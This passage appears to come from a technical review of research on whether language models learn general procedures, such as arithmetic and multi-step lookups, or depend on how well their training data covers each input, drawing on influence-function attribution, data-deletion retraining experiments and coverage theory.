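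In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) removed data from pretraining, though they used small models and studied a simpler ability. They looked at induction heads, parts of a network that continue a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. They removed up to 10% of the training samples from the period when these heads form, choosing the samples with the most influence on them. The heads formed later but eventually became about as strong as they did with the full data. Removing random samples had almost no effect. The high-influence samples therefore affected how soon the heads formed, but the rest of the data was enough to produce them. If arithmetic methods work the same way, removing the top slope documents might delay the ability without preventing it.

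The tasks in Ruis and colleagues' study were also very easy, yet the 35B model solved at least 80% of the linear equations only when the researchers chose equations with positive solutions. A learned procedure for linear equations would also work for negative solutions. The influential documents may teach a method that the model can apply only to some inputs.

### Comparing output probabilities with the training text

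Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, studied the same contrast between facts and reasoning, mainly with methods other than influence functions. They asked how closely the probabilities a model gives to correct answers follow the frequencies of phrases in its training data.

For each task, they collected pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer. They then counted the training documents that contain both phrases and divided by the count for the question's phrase:

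$$P(\text{answer phrase} \mid \text{question phrase}) = \frac{\text{count of both together}}{\text{count of question phrase}}$$

If a question phrase appears 1,000 times in the training data and appears together with its answer phrase in 50 documents, the ratio is 0.05. Wang and colleagues define distributional memorization as the rank correlation between these ratios and the model's own probabilities. A high correlation means that the model tends to assign an answer a higher probability when the training data pairs it with the question more often.

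Wang and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. On the MMLU exam questions, it was lower, fell as the models grew, and was generally weaker for subjects that need reasoning. On GSM8K, there was no significant correlation. The researchers conclude that models rely more on memorization for factual questions and more on generalization for reasoning.

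The result for facts agrees with other evidence that models answer more accurately when a fact appears more often in the training data. The result for mathematics is much weaker, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, which left little successful reasoning to explain. Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so a model that gave almost arbitrary probabilities to the steps of a solution would also appear to generalize. Their measure counts only particular phrases, so it would also miss memorization in a model that had memorized whole solutions with different numbers.

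They checked their results with a gradient method similar to TracIn. It found the most influence for TriviaQA, less for MMLU and the least for translation, but they did not apply it to GSM8K. Their study therefore provides independent support for Ruis and colleagues' findings about facts, but very little for those about mathematics.

### Newer reasoning models

Developers now often train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and the training program rewards the successful ones. This makes tracing harder because, as *RL-IF* (2026) notes, most attribution methods assume a fixed training distribution, but here the model keeps producing new training examples as it changes. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calculates influence scores for such solutions, but it uses them to weight each solution in training, not to trace finished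 answers back to pretraining documents.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) provides more direct evidence by studying models before reinforcement learning. Such a model is more likely to reason through a problem if its response begins with certain words, such as "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in 100 billion tokens of data from a late stage of pretraining and trained the model on the result. Starting a response with "Chicken" then also led the model to reason on a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to begin with the original cue, "Okay".

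The researchers changed the data and retrained the model, so this is causal evidence, unlike a correlation between influence scores. It shows that an arbitrary association with a single word can teach a model when to reason, but not where the model learned how to reason. Influence scores for a whole written solution combine the two, so a document may score highly because it teaches the model to begin a worked solution, even if it contributes nothing to the calculation.

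## Arithmetic learned from a fully known training set

Ruis and colleagues could score only a sample of the pretraining text, and nobody repeated the pretraining without the most influential documents. Small models trained on computer-generated arithmetic avoid both limitations, because the researchers know the full training set and retraining is practical. In one such experiment, a model solved every test problem of a kind absent from its training data, but solved none when trained without one type of text.

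### Common and rare numbers

Earlier researchers could only count how often terms appeared in the training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested three language models with up to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. The Pile is an 800-gigabyte public text collection, so the researchers could count how often each number appeared in it. They gave each model a few solved examples followed by a question such as "What is 23 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was at most 50.

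The largest model, GPT-J, was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23, which is rarer in the Pile. Razeghi and colleagues summarized such differences by comparing the most and least common tenths of the first numbers:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}_{\text{top } 10\%} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom } 10\%}$$

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J averaged 36% accuracy on multiplication, with a gap of 78 points between the more common numbers and the rarer ones. On addition it averaged 88%, with a gap of 17 points. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the training data, so the model had plenty of text to learn them from.

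Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24. The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers is good evidence that GPT-J had not learned a reliable procedure for multiplication, but it doesn't show that the model was recalling answers. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and 10 × 37 is easier than 87 × 37 by any method. The researchers make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may have missed other differences between common and rare numbers. To test whether frequency itself matters, someone would have to change the frequencies and retrain the model.

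Newer models have trouble with long numbers, and the frequency of each complete number in the training data explains little of this. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2025 to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits and to write only the answer. Almost no sum of two random 20-digit numbers can have appeared in training, so the correct answers were not copies, but accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. Most errors fitted one of two slips in ordinary long addition, either shifting one number sideways or getting a carry wrong in a column that added up to 9 or 10. These slips accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

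The carry errors were largely independent. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability $p$, it gets all $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$. At an error rate of 2%, the model gets a problem with ten borderline carries right 82% of the time. GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads numbers in groups of three digits. Accuracy can therefore vary between inputs for reasons unrelated to which sums were in the training data.

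### Exact copies of test sums

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) checked directly for copies by searching 2.6 million public records from the post-training of a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Post-training covers the stages of training that follow pretraining.

| Digits in each number | Test sums found in post-training data | Accuracy of the final model |
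|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 of 98 | 100% |
| 4 | 1 of 98 | 82% |
| 6 | 0 of 98 | 70% |

The only four-digit match was 9999 + 1 = 10000. The accuracies exclude responses the model never finished, which were common for longer numbers, so they somewhat overstate how well the model did.

There are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, so a large training set will contain most of them, and high accuracy on such sums is weak evidence of generalization. There are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers. The model got most four-digit sums right even though the post-training data contained almost no copies of them, but Dalton did not search the much larger pretraining data.

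Accuracy and overlap both fall as the numbers get longer, but longer sums also require more steps, so the table does not show that missing copies cause the errors. The arrangement of digits also mattered. Across three versions of the model, accuracy was 97% to 100% on sums where a carry ran through every column, and 66% to 74% on sums whose digits looked as though they would produce a long chain of carries but did not. Both groups had the same mix of lengths.

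### A new order of operations

*MathaMAGICal* trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and a program generated the other half. Each generated problem had a starting number and two operations and appeared in one of four types of text. The table shows how each type would present the problem "start with 17, multiply by 2, add 6".

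| Type of text | Presentation |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | The problem in a fixed layout, then each step with its result, 34 and 40 |
| Verbal procedures | A short sentence for each step, such as "Multiply by 2 to get 34" |
| Code traces | Three lines of code that set x to 17, double it and add 6, with the results in comments |
| Primitive facts | Each operation alone, with a new starting number: 88 × 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418 |

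The four types had equal numbers of tokens, and the average problem appeared about equally often in each.

The test consisted of 200 problems that required adding first and then multiplying, an order that none of the training problems used. One example was to start with 7, add 45 and multiply by 3 to get 156. The 152-million-parameter model solved all 200 a third of the way through training and continued to solve them all until the end. The web text does not explain these results. The researchers searched the web documents in the smaller corpus and found no copies of the test problems, and models trained without the generated arithmetic solved none of them.

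Only the order of the two steps was new in these problems. The training data included subtraction followed by multiplication and addition followed by subtraction, so the model had seen additions come first and multiplications come second. No test problem appeared in full in the training data, but the model had probably seen nearly all of the individual calculations. About 1.4 million of its 7.1 million distinct training problems began with an addition, and only 297,000 such additions were possible (3,000 starting numbers times 99 amounts to add). The model could also write down the first result before starting on the second step.

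It did much worse when the numbers themselves were outside the training range. Training had used amounts up to 99 for addition and subtraction, and multipliers up to 12. On single operations, none of the nine models that had learned arithmetic got more than 0.5% right when adding or subtracting three-digit amounts, or more than 4% when multiplying by 16. The main 152-million-parameter model did show some ability beyond its range. It got 47.5% right when multiplying four-digit numbers, only about a quarter of which were in range, but none right with five-digit numbers.

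Accuracy also depended on wording. The models reached up to 99% on problems written in symbols or in the fixed verbal style, but at most 2% on the same problems in ordinary English. The 152-million-parameter model may well have learned a procedure for two-step arithmetic with numbers of a certain size in a certain layout, but it had not learned one for arithmetic in general.

How a model reaches an answer may also change during training. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained another 86-million-parameter model from scratch on written solutions in Indonesian. It solved over 80% of held-out problems. They found that the model first learned to work through the steps and later became able to retrieve intermediate results without doing so.

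### Deleting one type of text at a time

To find out which training text the ability depended on, *MathaMAGICal* resumed training from a checkpoint where the larger model solved 17 of the 200 test problems. Each run deleted 3,200 blocks from a set of 25,600, each 512 tokens long, and trained the model on the remaining blocks eight times. For each type of text, three runs deleted blocks of that type, and another three runs deleted randomly chosen blocks.

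| Deleted blocks | Problems solved in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 143, 146, 155 | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 119, 126, 133 | 126 |
| Code traces | 137, 139, 141 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 142, 143, 146 | 143.7 |
| A quarter of the web text | 161, 163, 165 | 163 |

The drop to zero is the hardest result to interpret, because the test problems used the same layout as the worked examples. Without those examples, the model may have been unable to chain two calculations, or it may have stopped producing solutions in the required layout. It had seen many worked examples before the checkpoint but still went from 17 correct answers to none, which would fit forgetting the layout. Testing the same models in the verbal style might have separated the two explanations.

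The loss from deleting primitive facts is better evidence about calculation, because these facts share neither the test's layout nor its chained steps. But part of the loss may come from having less arithmetic overall. Deleting any of the four arithmetic types lowered the share of arithmetic in the remaining text from 50% to 43%, while random deletion left it unchanged. The runs that lost code traces or verbal procedures are therefore a fairer comparison, and the run without primitive facts solved 13 to 18 fewer problems than they did. The gain from deleting web text has a similar explanation, since that deletion raised the share of arithmetic to 57%.

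The pattern mostly held in other models. In three further experiments with 86-million-parameter models, deleting worked examples left no correct answers. Deleting primitive facts led the models to solve 7 to 17 fewer problems, but each condition had only two or three runs, so the smaller losses could be noise.

Text without any arithmetic also affected how well models learned arithmetic. The researchers pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, neither containing arithmetic, and then gave both models identical arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the other solved 26. Deleting the code traces from the arithmetic training lowered neither model's accuracy more than a random deletion did. The helpful code was in the pretraining data, so an attribution method that scored only the arithmetic phase would have missed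 its contribution.

### How far the attribution scores predicted retraining

The researchers also scored individual blocks with MAGIC, which works backwards through the recorded training steps. They then retrained the model without random sets of blocks and used the LDS to compare the predicted and measured effects.

Over a full run of the smaller model, MAGIC gave no usable score for 45% of the blocks. The quantity it carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies a number by about $10^{53}$, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent numbers much above $10^{38}$. Capping the growth gave every block a score, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. Each figure rests on 12 removals, so a moderate correlation remains possible, but these results don't justify relying on the scores.

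The method worked well over short stretches of training. The researchers scored four 100-step stretches of the larger model's training, each starting from a different checkpoint.

| Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

In one set of tests on the smaller model, the score fell from between 0.57 and 0.94 at 100 steps to 0.28 at 200 and −0.08 at 400. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' finding that errors accumulate with the number of steps. They also found that when developers use such scores to choose training data, looking only a few steps ahead often works at least as well as scoring the whole run.

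Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint did badly even over these short stretches, with an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21. Its rankings still looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful. Someone who judged the method by its top results would probably have trusted it.

MAGIC scored highly at predicting very small effects. Removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss on a test problem by 0.1% to 1%. Accuracy also barely changed within the stretches the researchers checked, by at most seven problems. MAGIC therefore predicted slight changes in the model's confidence, and the experiment does not show that any single block made an answer right or wrong.

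### Whether one example caused an answer

Suppose MAGIC gives a block of worked examples a high score for helping with "7, add 45, multiply by 3". For that training run, this means that the loss on the problem should rise if one removes the block and repeats the run with everything else in the same order. The LDS shows that such predictions are usually good.

The claim does not hold for other runs. When the researchers trained the smaller model on the same blocks with a different batch size, optimizer or damping setting, the block rankings from the two runs had a correlation of at most 0.09. Changing the random seed had the same effect. The top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Inaccurate scores are unlikely to be the main reason, because scores obtained with most of these settings predicted the results of retraining well within their own run. A block's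 effect seems to have depended on the rest of the training process.

So the claim that a model solved a problem because it trained on a particular block can be true of one training run and false of the next, even when both models solve the problem. This makes sense when millions of problems exercise the same few operations. A model needs to train on many of these problems, but which ones help depends on what it has already learned when it reaches them. By contrast, if a rare fact appears in only one document, every model that learns the fact must learn it from that document.

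Claims about types of text were more stable. Worked examples and primitive facts were consistently overrepresented across runs among the most helpful 5% of blocks, typically by a factor of two or more. But they were just as overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. A type of text can therefore dominate a list of influential examples without being helpful on average, and finding out whether it helps requires a deletion experiment. Ranking the four arithmetic types by their presence among the most helpful blocks gave the same order as ranking them by the damage from deleting them. With only four types, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24.

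The scores also varied between test problems. In one stretch of training, the block rankings for eight problems correlated with each other at only 0.08 to 0.42, although all eight required the same two operations. Ruis and colleagues took high correlations between questions as a sign of a shared method, but low correlations evidently do not rule one out.

### Arithmetic without zero

The add-then-multiply problems consisted of familiar parts. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) withheld one part, the number zero. They trained models on 10,000 problems with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, and left out every problem that used zero as one of its numbers or had zero as its answer. The symbol 0 still appeared at the end of answers such as 10 and 20, so the models had practice writing it.

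None of the models learned to use zero. They did well on new problems without it, but further training did not improve their results on problems that included it. Zeng and colleagues tried models the size of GPT-2 with no pretraining, with pretraining on ordinary web text, and with pretraining on web text with the arithmetic removed. They also tried two existing models with a billion parameters, which did no better. For these, they replaced the familiar digits with new symbols so that the models could not use what they already knew about zero.

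Including a small number of zero problems in the training set changed this quickly. With 64 among the 10,000 problems, the model pretrained on text without arithmetic got over 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples to reach a given accuracy than a model of the same size without language pretraining (95% confidence interval 41% to 56%). Pretraining helped the model learn from examples of zero but could not replace them. The pretraining text may have contained words such as "zero" and "nothing", but the researchers did not test whether the model used them.

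If the training data didn't determine what 0 means in a sum, the same would be true of any other missing digit, but Zeng and colleagues found that models did better when the missing digit was 4, 5 or 6. The hardest digits were 0, 1 and 9. When they repeated the experiment in base 8, where the highest digit is 7, the hardest were 0, 1 and 7. They suspect that models can interpolate between neighbouring digits but have trouble extending the number line at either end.

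The errors, analysed for one training run per digit, fit this idea. When 5 was missing from training and then appeared in a test problem, 80% of the wrong answers were what one would get by reading the 5 as a 6. When zero was missing, 41% were what one would get by reading it as a 4, and 35% by reading it as a 5. The model placed 5 next to its true position but treated zero as a number from the middle of the range.

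## Two-step lookup tasks in which coverage can be computed exactly

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) replaces arithmetic with random lookup tables. A model can solve an unseen sum in several ways, because numbers have an order and addition follows general rules. With random tables, it can get an unseen input right only by substituting one piece of input for another that behaves the same way. An algorithm can list every input that such substitutions can reach, so the researchers could check whether models succeed on those inputs and how much evidence they need.

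In the basic task, the input is three tokens and the output is one:

$$t = f_2\big(f_1(x_1, x_2),\ x_3\big)$$

The function $f_1$ looks up the first two tokens in a table and returns an intermediate value. The function $f_2$ looks up that value together with the third token in a second table and returns the final output. A program fills both tables at random. The model is given the three tokens and the final output, but never the intermediate value.

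### Fragments that behave alike

The first two tokens form a fragment, and the third is its context. Two fragments are functionally equivalent if they appear in the same contexts in the training data and always give the same output there. The minimum number of shared contexts required as evidence of equivalence is k.

In symbols, let $D$ be the set of training inputs and write $(u, w)$ for the input with fragment $u$ and context $w$. The contexts that fragments $u$ and $v$ share are

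$$C(u, v) = \{\,w : (u, w) \in D \text{ and } (v, w) \in D\,\}$$

and the fragments are functionally k-equivalent, written $u \equiv_k v$, if

$$|C(u, v)| \ge k \quad\text{and}\quad f(u, w) = f(v, w)\ \text{ for every } w \in C(u, v)$$

The general definition allows a fragment to occupy any positions in the input, not just the first two.

The substitution graph has a node for every possible input, including those outside the training data. An edge joins $(u, w)$ and $(v, w)$ whenever $u \equiv_k v$. The k-coverage of $D$ is the set of inputs that some path in this graph connects to a training input.

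Here is a small training set, in which different letters stand for different tokens:

| Training input | Output |
|---|---|
| a, b, e | p |
| c, d, e | p |
| a, b, f | q |
| g, h, m | r |

The fragments (a, b) and (c, d) both give the output p when followed by e, so they are equivalent at k = 1. Swapping one for the other turns the training input (a, b, f) into (c, d, f), so (c, d, f) is covered and its predicted output is q. At k = 2, (c, d, f) is not covered, because the two fragments share only one context. The input (g, h, f) isn't covered even at k = 1, because (g, h) appeared only before m, where no other fragment appeared.

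Substitutions can form chains. Suppose the training set also contained (c, d, n) and (i, j, n) with the same output. Then (i, j) could replace (c, d), and (c, d) could replace (a, b), so (i, j, f) would be covered even though (i, j) and (a, b) never shared a context.

### Accuracy and the strength of the evidence

The main experiment used 50 tokens, so each table had 2,500 entries. The researchers set aside 30% of each table and built the training data only from the rest. This left about 61,000 possible inputs, and they drew 10,000 of these at random. They trained a GPT-2 model with 96 million parameters from scratch for up to 50,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

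One test set contained in-domain inputs, the researchers' term for new combinations of table entries that had each appeared in training. Every input in the other test set needed at least one entry that had never appeared in training. For each in-domain input, the researchers found the highest k at which it was still covered.

Accuracy rose strongly with k. The model got inputs with a high k right early in training, while its accuracy on those with a low k improved late and was still lower at the end. On inputs outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance level, about 1 in 50, however long training lasted.

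That last result was inevitable, because the other entries in a random table provide no information about a missing one. It mainly confirms that the test had no leaks. The differences among covered inputs are more informative, because the training data contained every table entry those inputs needed. But a fragment that occurs in more training examples also tends to share more contexts with other fragments, so some of the pattern may reflect frequency alone.

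One shared context was rarely enough. With 5,000 training examples, every in-domain test input was already covered at k = 1, but the model needed about 20,000 to get nearly all of them right within 100 epochs of fitting the training data. A short calculation suggests why. Two random fragments have the same intermediate value with a probability of 1/50. If their values differ, they still give the same output in any one context with a probability of 1/50. After a single match, the chance that the fragments are really equivalent is

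$$\frac{1/50}{1/50 + (49/50)(1/50)} \approx 0.51$$

After two matches it is 98%. A model that trusted every single match would make about as many false substitutions as correct ones.

Chang, Park and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal states for different fragments. They compared the average for fragments with the same intermediate value to the average for fragments with different values. According to their conference poster, the gap between the two averages was 0.50 for inputs with a k above 3, 0.43 at k = 3, 0.28 for lower k and zero outside coverage. Replacing these internal states with those from another input changed the model's answer, so its answers depended on them. The model had evidently formed something like the intermediate value, although no training example included one.

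### How much data complete coverage takes

Covering every in-domain input takes more data as the number of tokens grows, and we can estimate how much. With $n$ tokens and $N$ training examples, each of the $n^3$ possible inputs is in the training set with probability about $p = N/n^3$, so two fragments with the same intermediate value share about $np^2$ contexts. When $np^2$ is small, the chance that they share at least $k$ contexts is roughly $(np^2)^k/k!$.

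About $n$ fragments have any given intermediate value. For chains of substitutions to connect them all, each fragment needs at least a few partners. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this means

$$n\,(np^2)^k \approx 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx n^{-0.5 - 0.5/k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N = n^3 p \approx n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. Chang, Park and colleagues prove that, if $n$ is large enough, a learner that generalizes throughout k-coverage will almost certainly get every in-domain input right with this much data. They also prove that, for k of at least 2, there are two-step tasks on which such a learner will almost certainly fail with less data.

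They then measured how much data real models needed to reach 99% accuracy on in-domain inputs, using 50 to 200 tokens. Besides the two-step task, they tested one with three steps in a row and one in which two separate lookups feed a third. These are the fitted exponents:

| Parameters | Two steps | Two lookups feeding a third | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
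| 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |

An exponent of 2.26 means that doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data requirement by 4.8. Making the model about 20 times larger did not reduce the exponent for the two-step or three-step task. The exponent did fall for the middle task, but the researchers determined each data requirement only to within about 25%, and an error of that size at one end of the range could shift an exponent by up to 0.2. Mamba, which has a different architecture, had an exponent of 2.00 on the two-step task.

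All the two-step results lie within the predicted range of 2 to 2.5. This is encouraging but not a strict test, because the range is wide and the theory doesn't determine which k a real model needs. The stability across model sizes is better evidence that training data limits these models' abilities more than their size does.

### A token that acts along two paths

In another version of the task, the second token is an input to both lookups, so two fragments with the same intermediate value are interchangeable only if their second tokens also match. With 50 tokens, a fragment has about 50 others with the same intermediate value, but on average only one of those has the same second token. The model therefore has far fewer substitutions to learn from.

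GPT-2 did not master this task within the usual training time, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible inputs in its training set. Neither the 1.5-billion-parameter model nor Mamba solved the problem. After 36,000 epochs, one GPT-2 model reached 96%, but its internal states still grouped fragments by the intermediate value and the second token together, rather than by the intermediate value alone. So the model had learned separate cases instead of a single reusable first step. Chang, Park and colleagues call this path ambiguity. They suggest it might partly explain why language models have trouble with planning, where one early choice can affect the outcome in several ways, but they did not test this.

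The researchers also trained models to write each intermediate value before the answer, a method called chain-of-thought. This turns a three-step problem into three single lookups. The exponent for three steps fell from about 2.6 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three and five steps then had nearly the same exponent. When a token affected the answer through two paths, writing out the intermediate value improved accuracy but did not make it perfect, and the model's internal states still depended partly on the second token.

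### Generalization outside coverage

Real tasks are seldom random tables. Chang, Park and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms by which a model can get a new input right:

- Functional equivalence is the substitution described above, which works only within coverage.
- Function properties are rules that hold for every input of a function. If a model has learned that the order of the numbers in a sum doesn't matter, it can get 7 + 3 from 3 + 7 without having seen 7 in first place.
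- A shared operator is a function that the task uses at more than one step. A model that applies the same computation at both steps can use what it learned at one step for the other.

The second and third mechanisms can succeed outside coverage, but the experiments are designed to exclude both. In a random table, the entry for (3, 7) is unrelated to the entry for (7, 3). The two steps use unrelated tables, so learning one doesn't help with the other. The coverage limit therefore applies to substitution, not to neural network learning in general. The researchers describe their list of mechanisms as preliminary.

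*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for the third mechanism. The researchers trained models on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combine two of them, such as who is married to the performer of a song. During training, 5% of the facts appeared only on their own, never in a combined question. An ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, never learned to combine two of these facts. A model that ran its input through the same layers two or more times learned to do so, but only after a long period in which it could combine only the other facts.

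Their explanation is that an ordinary transformer looks up the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later ones, which have separate parameters. A fact the model has seen only on its own may be stored only in the early layers, where the second step can't use it. Reusing the layers makes every fact available at both steps. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model with reused layers also fell short of perfect accuracy on such questions, but in earlier work, writing out the intermediate step had brought accuracy to nearly 100%.

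An ordinary transformer can also succeed on combinations not seen in training if the training data presents the facts differently. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) also trained a GPT-2-like model on a second copy of each individual fact, with a placeholder in front that moved the fact to where the second step normally takes place. The model then learned to combine the held-out facts. It failed when only the held-out facts appeared in the new position, and succeeded in part when only some of them did. Without any combined questions in training, it could not combine even the other facts.

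### New sequences of familiar operations

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, made the task part of the input, whereas Chang, Park and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied the data. Their models received a list of operations and a string of letters, and had to apply the operations to the string in order. The models were tested on sequences of operations missing from training. Direct models learned only from final outputs, while step-by-step models also learned from intermediate outputs.

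In one dataset, each of six operations replaced every letter with another according to a random one-to-one table. Step-by-step models were almost perfect on new sequences of the same length. Direct models got none right, even with only two operations.

This failure is more informative than the model's guessing on uncovered inputs in the lookup task, because here the training data does determine the answers. Suppose the model must apply A and then B to the letter x, but "A then B" is missing from training. Suppose also that A turns x into the same letter that C turns y into. Then "x, A" and "y, C" give the same output when followed by any operation D, so if "C then B" is in the training data, its output for y is the missing answer. In the terms of the lookup task, "x, A" and "y, C" are equivalent fragments, and the test input is covered as long as training also includes both fragments followed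 by the same D. A single match between their outputs can't be a coincidence, because the tables are one-to-one.

So coverage limits what substitution can achieve but doesn't guarantee that a model will substitute. There was little evidence here, with at most three operations available to serve as D. Longer training might also have changed the result, since training lasted only 100 to 200 epochs and inputs with little support in the lookup task needed far longer.

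The direct models did much better when Pruthi and colleagues added an operation that does nothing. "Nothing, then A, then B" is a different sequence from "A, then nothing, then B", but both do the same thing to every string. The researchers call two sequences composition equivalent if they have the same overall effect:

$$F \sim F' \quad\text{if}\quad F(x) = F'(x)\ \text{ for every input } x \text{ under consideration}$$

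They argue that a sequence should count as new only if its overall function is new. By that standard, a direct model that handles a rearranged sequence may only be applying a function it had already learned.

To test this, they used ordinary string operations, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or keeping the most frequent letter. They varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. These are the direct models' accuracies on sequences of six operations:

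| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

However, the definition of "equivalent" was loose. The researchers linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1% of test strings, then treated every chain of linked sequences as one class. When they required a match on 95% of strings, direct models reached 84% accuracy on sequences with no equivalent in training. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to weaker equivalences that the stricter threshold excludes. But a sequence that matches a training sequence on only some strings computes a different function, so the models could handle at least some new functions that partly overlapped with ones seen in training. The near-zero result applies to functions with almost no overlap.

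They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, a larger pretrained model, to predict the output of computer programs. Accuracy on a program improved much more if the fine-tuning data contained other programs written for the same problem. They could not control the other differences between these programs, so they don't claim that equivalence is the only cause.

The second factor in their study is module coverage, which measures how well the training data represents each operation in the positions and next to the neighbours that it has in the test. For positions, they compute

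$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i} P_{\text{test}}(T_j = i)\, \ln\frac{P_{\text{test}}(T_j = i)}{P_{\text{train}}(T_j = i)}$$

where $k$ is now the number of operations in a sequence and $T_j$ is the operation in position $j$. The measure is zero if training and test use each operation equally often in each position. Suppose there are only two operations, and sorting comes first in 90% of training sequences but in 10% of test sequences. The first position then contributes $0.8 \ln 9$, or about 1.76, to the sum. If an operation appears in a position only in the test, the measure is infinite.

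Accuracy fell steadily as this measure rose, for both step-by-step and direct models. Models that wrote out the intermediate results therefore didn't need an equivalent sequence in training, but they still needed to have seen each operation in a similar position. Some of the fall occurred because skewing the positions also left fewer distinct sequences in the training set. Pruthi and colleagues checked this by training other models on equally few sequences without the skew. For the string operations, the skew still lowered accuracy, though by less than the first comparison had suggested.

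## What dependence on coverage shows about whether a model learned a procedure

In most of these experiments, a model's accuracy depended on what its training data contained. One might conclude that the models have learned nothing general. That argument has three steps:

1. A correct answer becomes wrong when researchers remove certain training examples and retrain the model.
2. A model with a general procedure would not need those examples.
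3. So the model has no general procedure.

Researchers can check the first step by experiment if they retrain often enough to distinguish the effect from run-to-run noise. The second step is false as stated, because models learn procedures from data and removing enough of it will prevent that learning. In *MathaMAGICal*, a model solved arithmetic problems of a kind it had never seen, but solved none after further training without worked examples. A model that looked up answers would also fail without the examples it relied on, so the failure isn't evidence for either a learned procedure or lookup over the other.

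A narrower version of the second step is more plausible. A learned procedure runs the same computation on every input, so a model that has one shouldn't need separate examples close to each input. Accuracy that varies with how common each input was in training is therefore stronger evidence against a procedure than the loss of a whole skill is. Even then, the third step goes too far, because a model may have a procedure that works only for some inputs or that it carries out unreliably.

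### Predictions for four observations

| Observation | Learned procedure | Reliance on nearby examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples that influence different queries | Largely the same | Different for each query |
| Accuracy as the number of similar training examples rises | Flat, among equally hard inputs | Rises |
| Removing a query's nearest examples | No worse than removing as many distant ones from the same task | Much worse, but only for that query and similar ones |
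| Wrong answers | Results of a faulty step | Right answers to similar training inputs |

The first row follows from the influence function. Suppose a procedure has one adjustable parameter, and let $g$ be the slope of an example's loss with respect to it. The influence of training example $z$ on query $q$ is then

$$I(z, q) = -\frac{g(q)\, g(z)}{H}$$

The query contributes only the factor $g(q)$, which is the same for every training example. Any two queries therefore rank the training examples in the same order, or in reverse order if their slopes have opposite signs. For a nearest-neighbour learner, distant queries have no influential examples in common. Real networks have far more parameters, so the correlations will be weaker. Ruis and colleagues found high correlations between slope questions, as we would expect if the model used one method for all of them, though a shared layout may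 explain some of the correlations. In *MathaMAGICal*, problems with the same two operations had low correlations, so a low correlation doesn't rule out that the model learned a procedure.

For the second row, suppose each of $n$ similar training examples independently has a probability $r$ of supplying the right answer. Accuracy is then $1 - (1-r)^n$. If $r$ is 0.2, accuracy is 20% with one such example and 89% with ten. If the model has learned a procedure, accuracy is the same however many similar examples there are. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. A 321-parameter network trained to multiply numbers of 2 to 6 bits got every test problem right at lengths up to 4,096 bits. Its design helped because it applies the same small rule at every position. Even with this design, only 3 of 10 training runs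 succeeded for an 81-parameter version.

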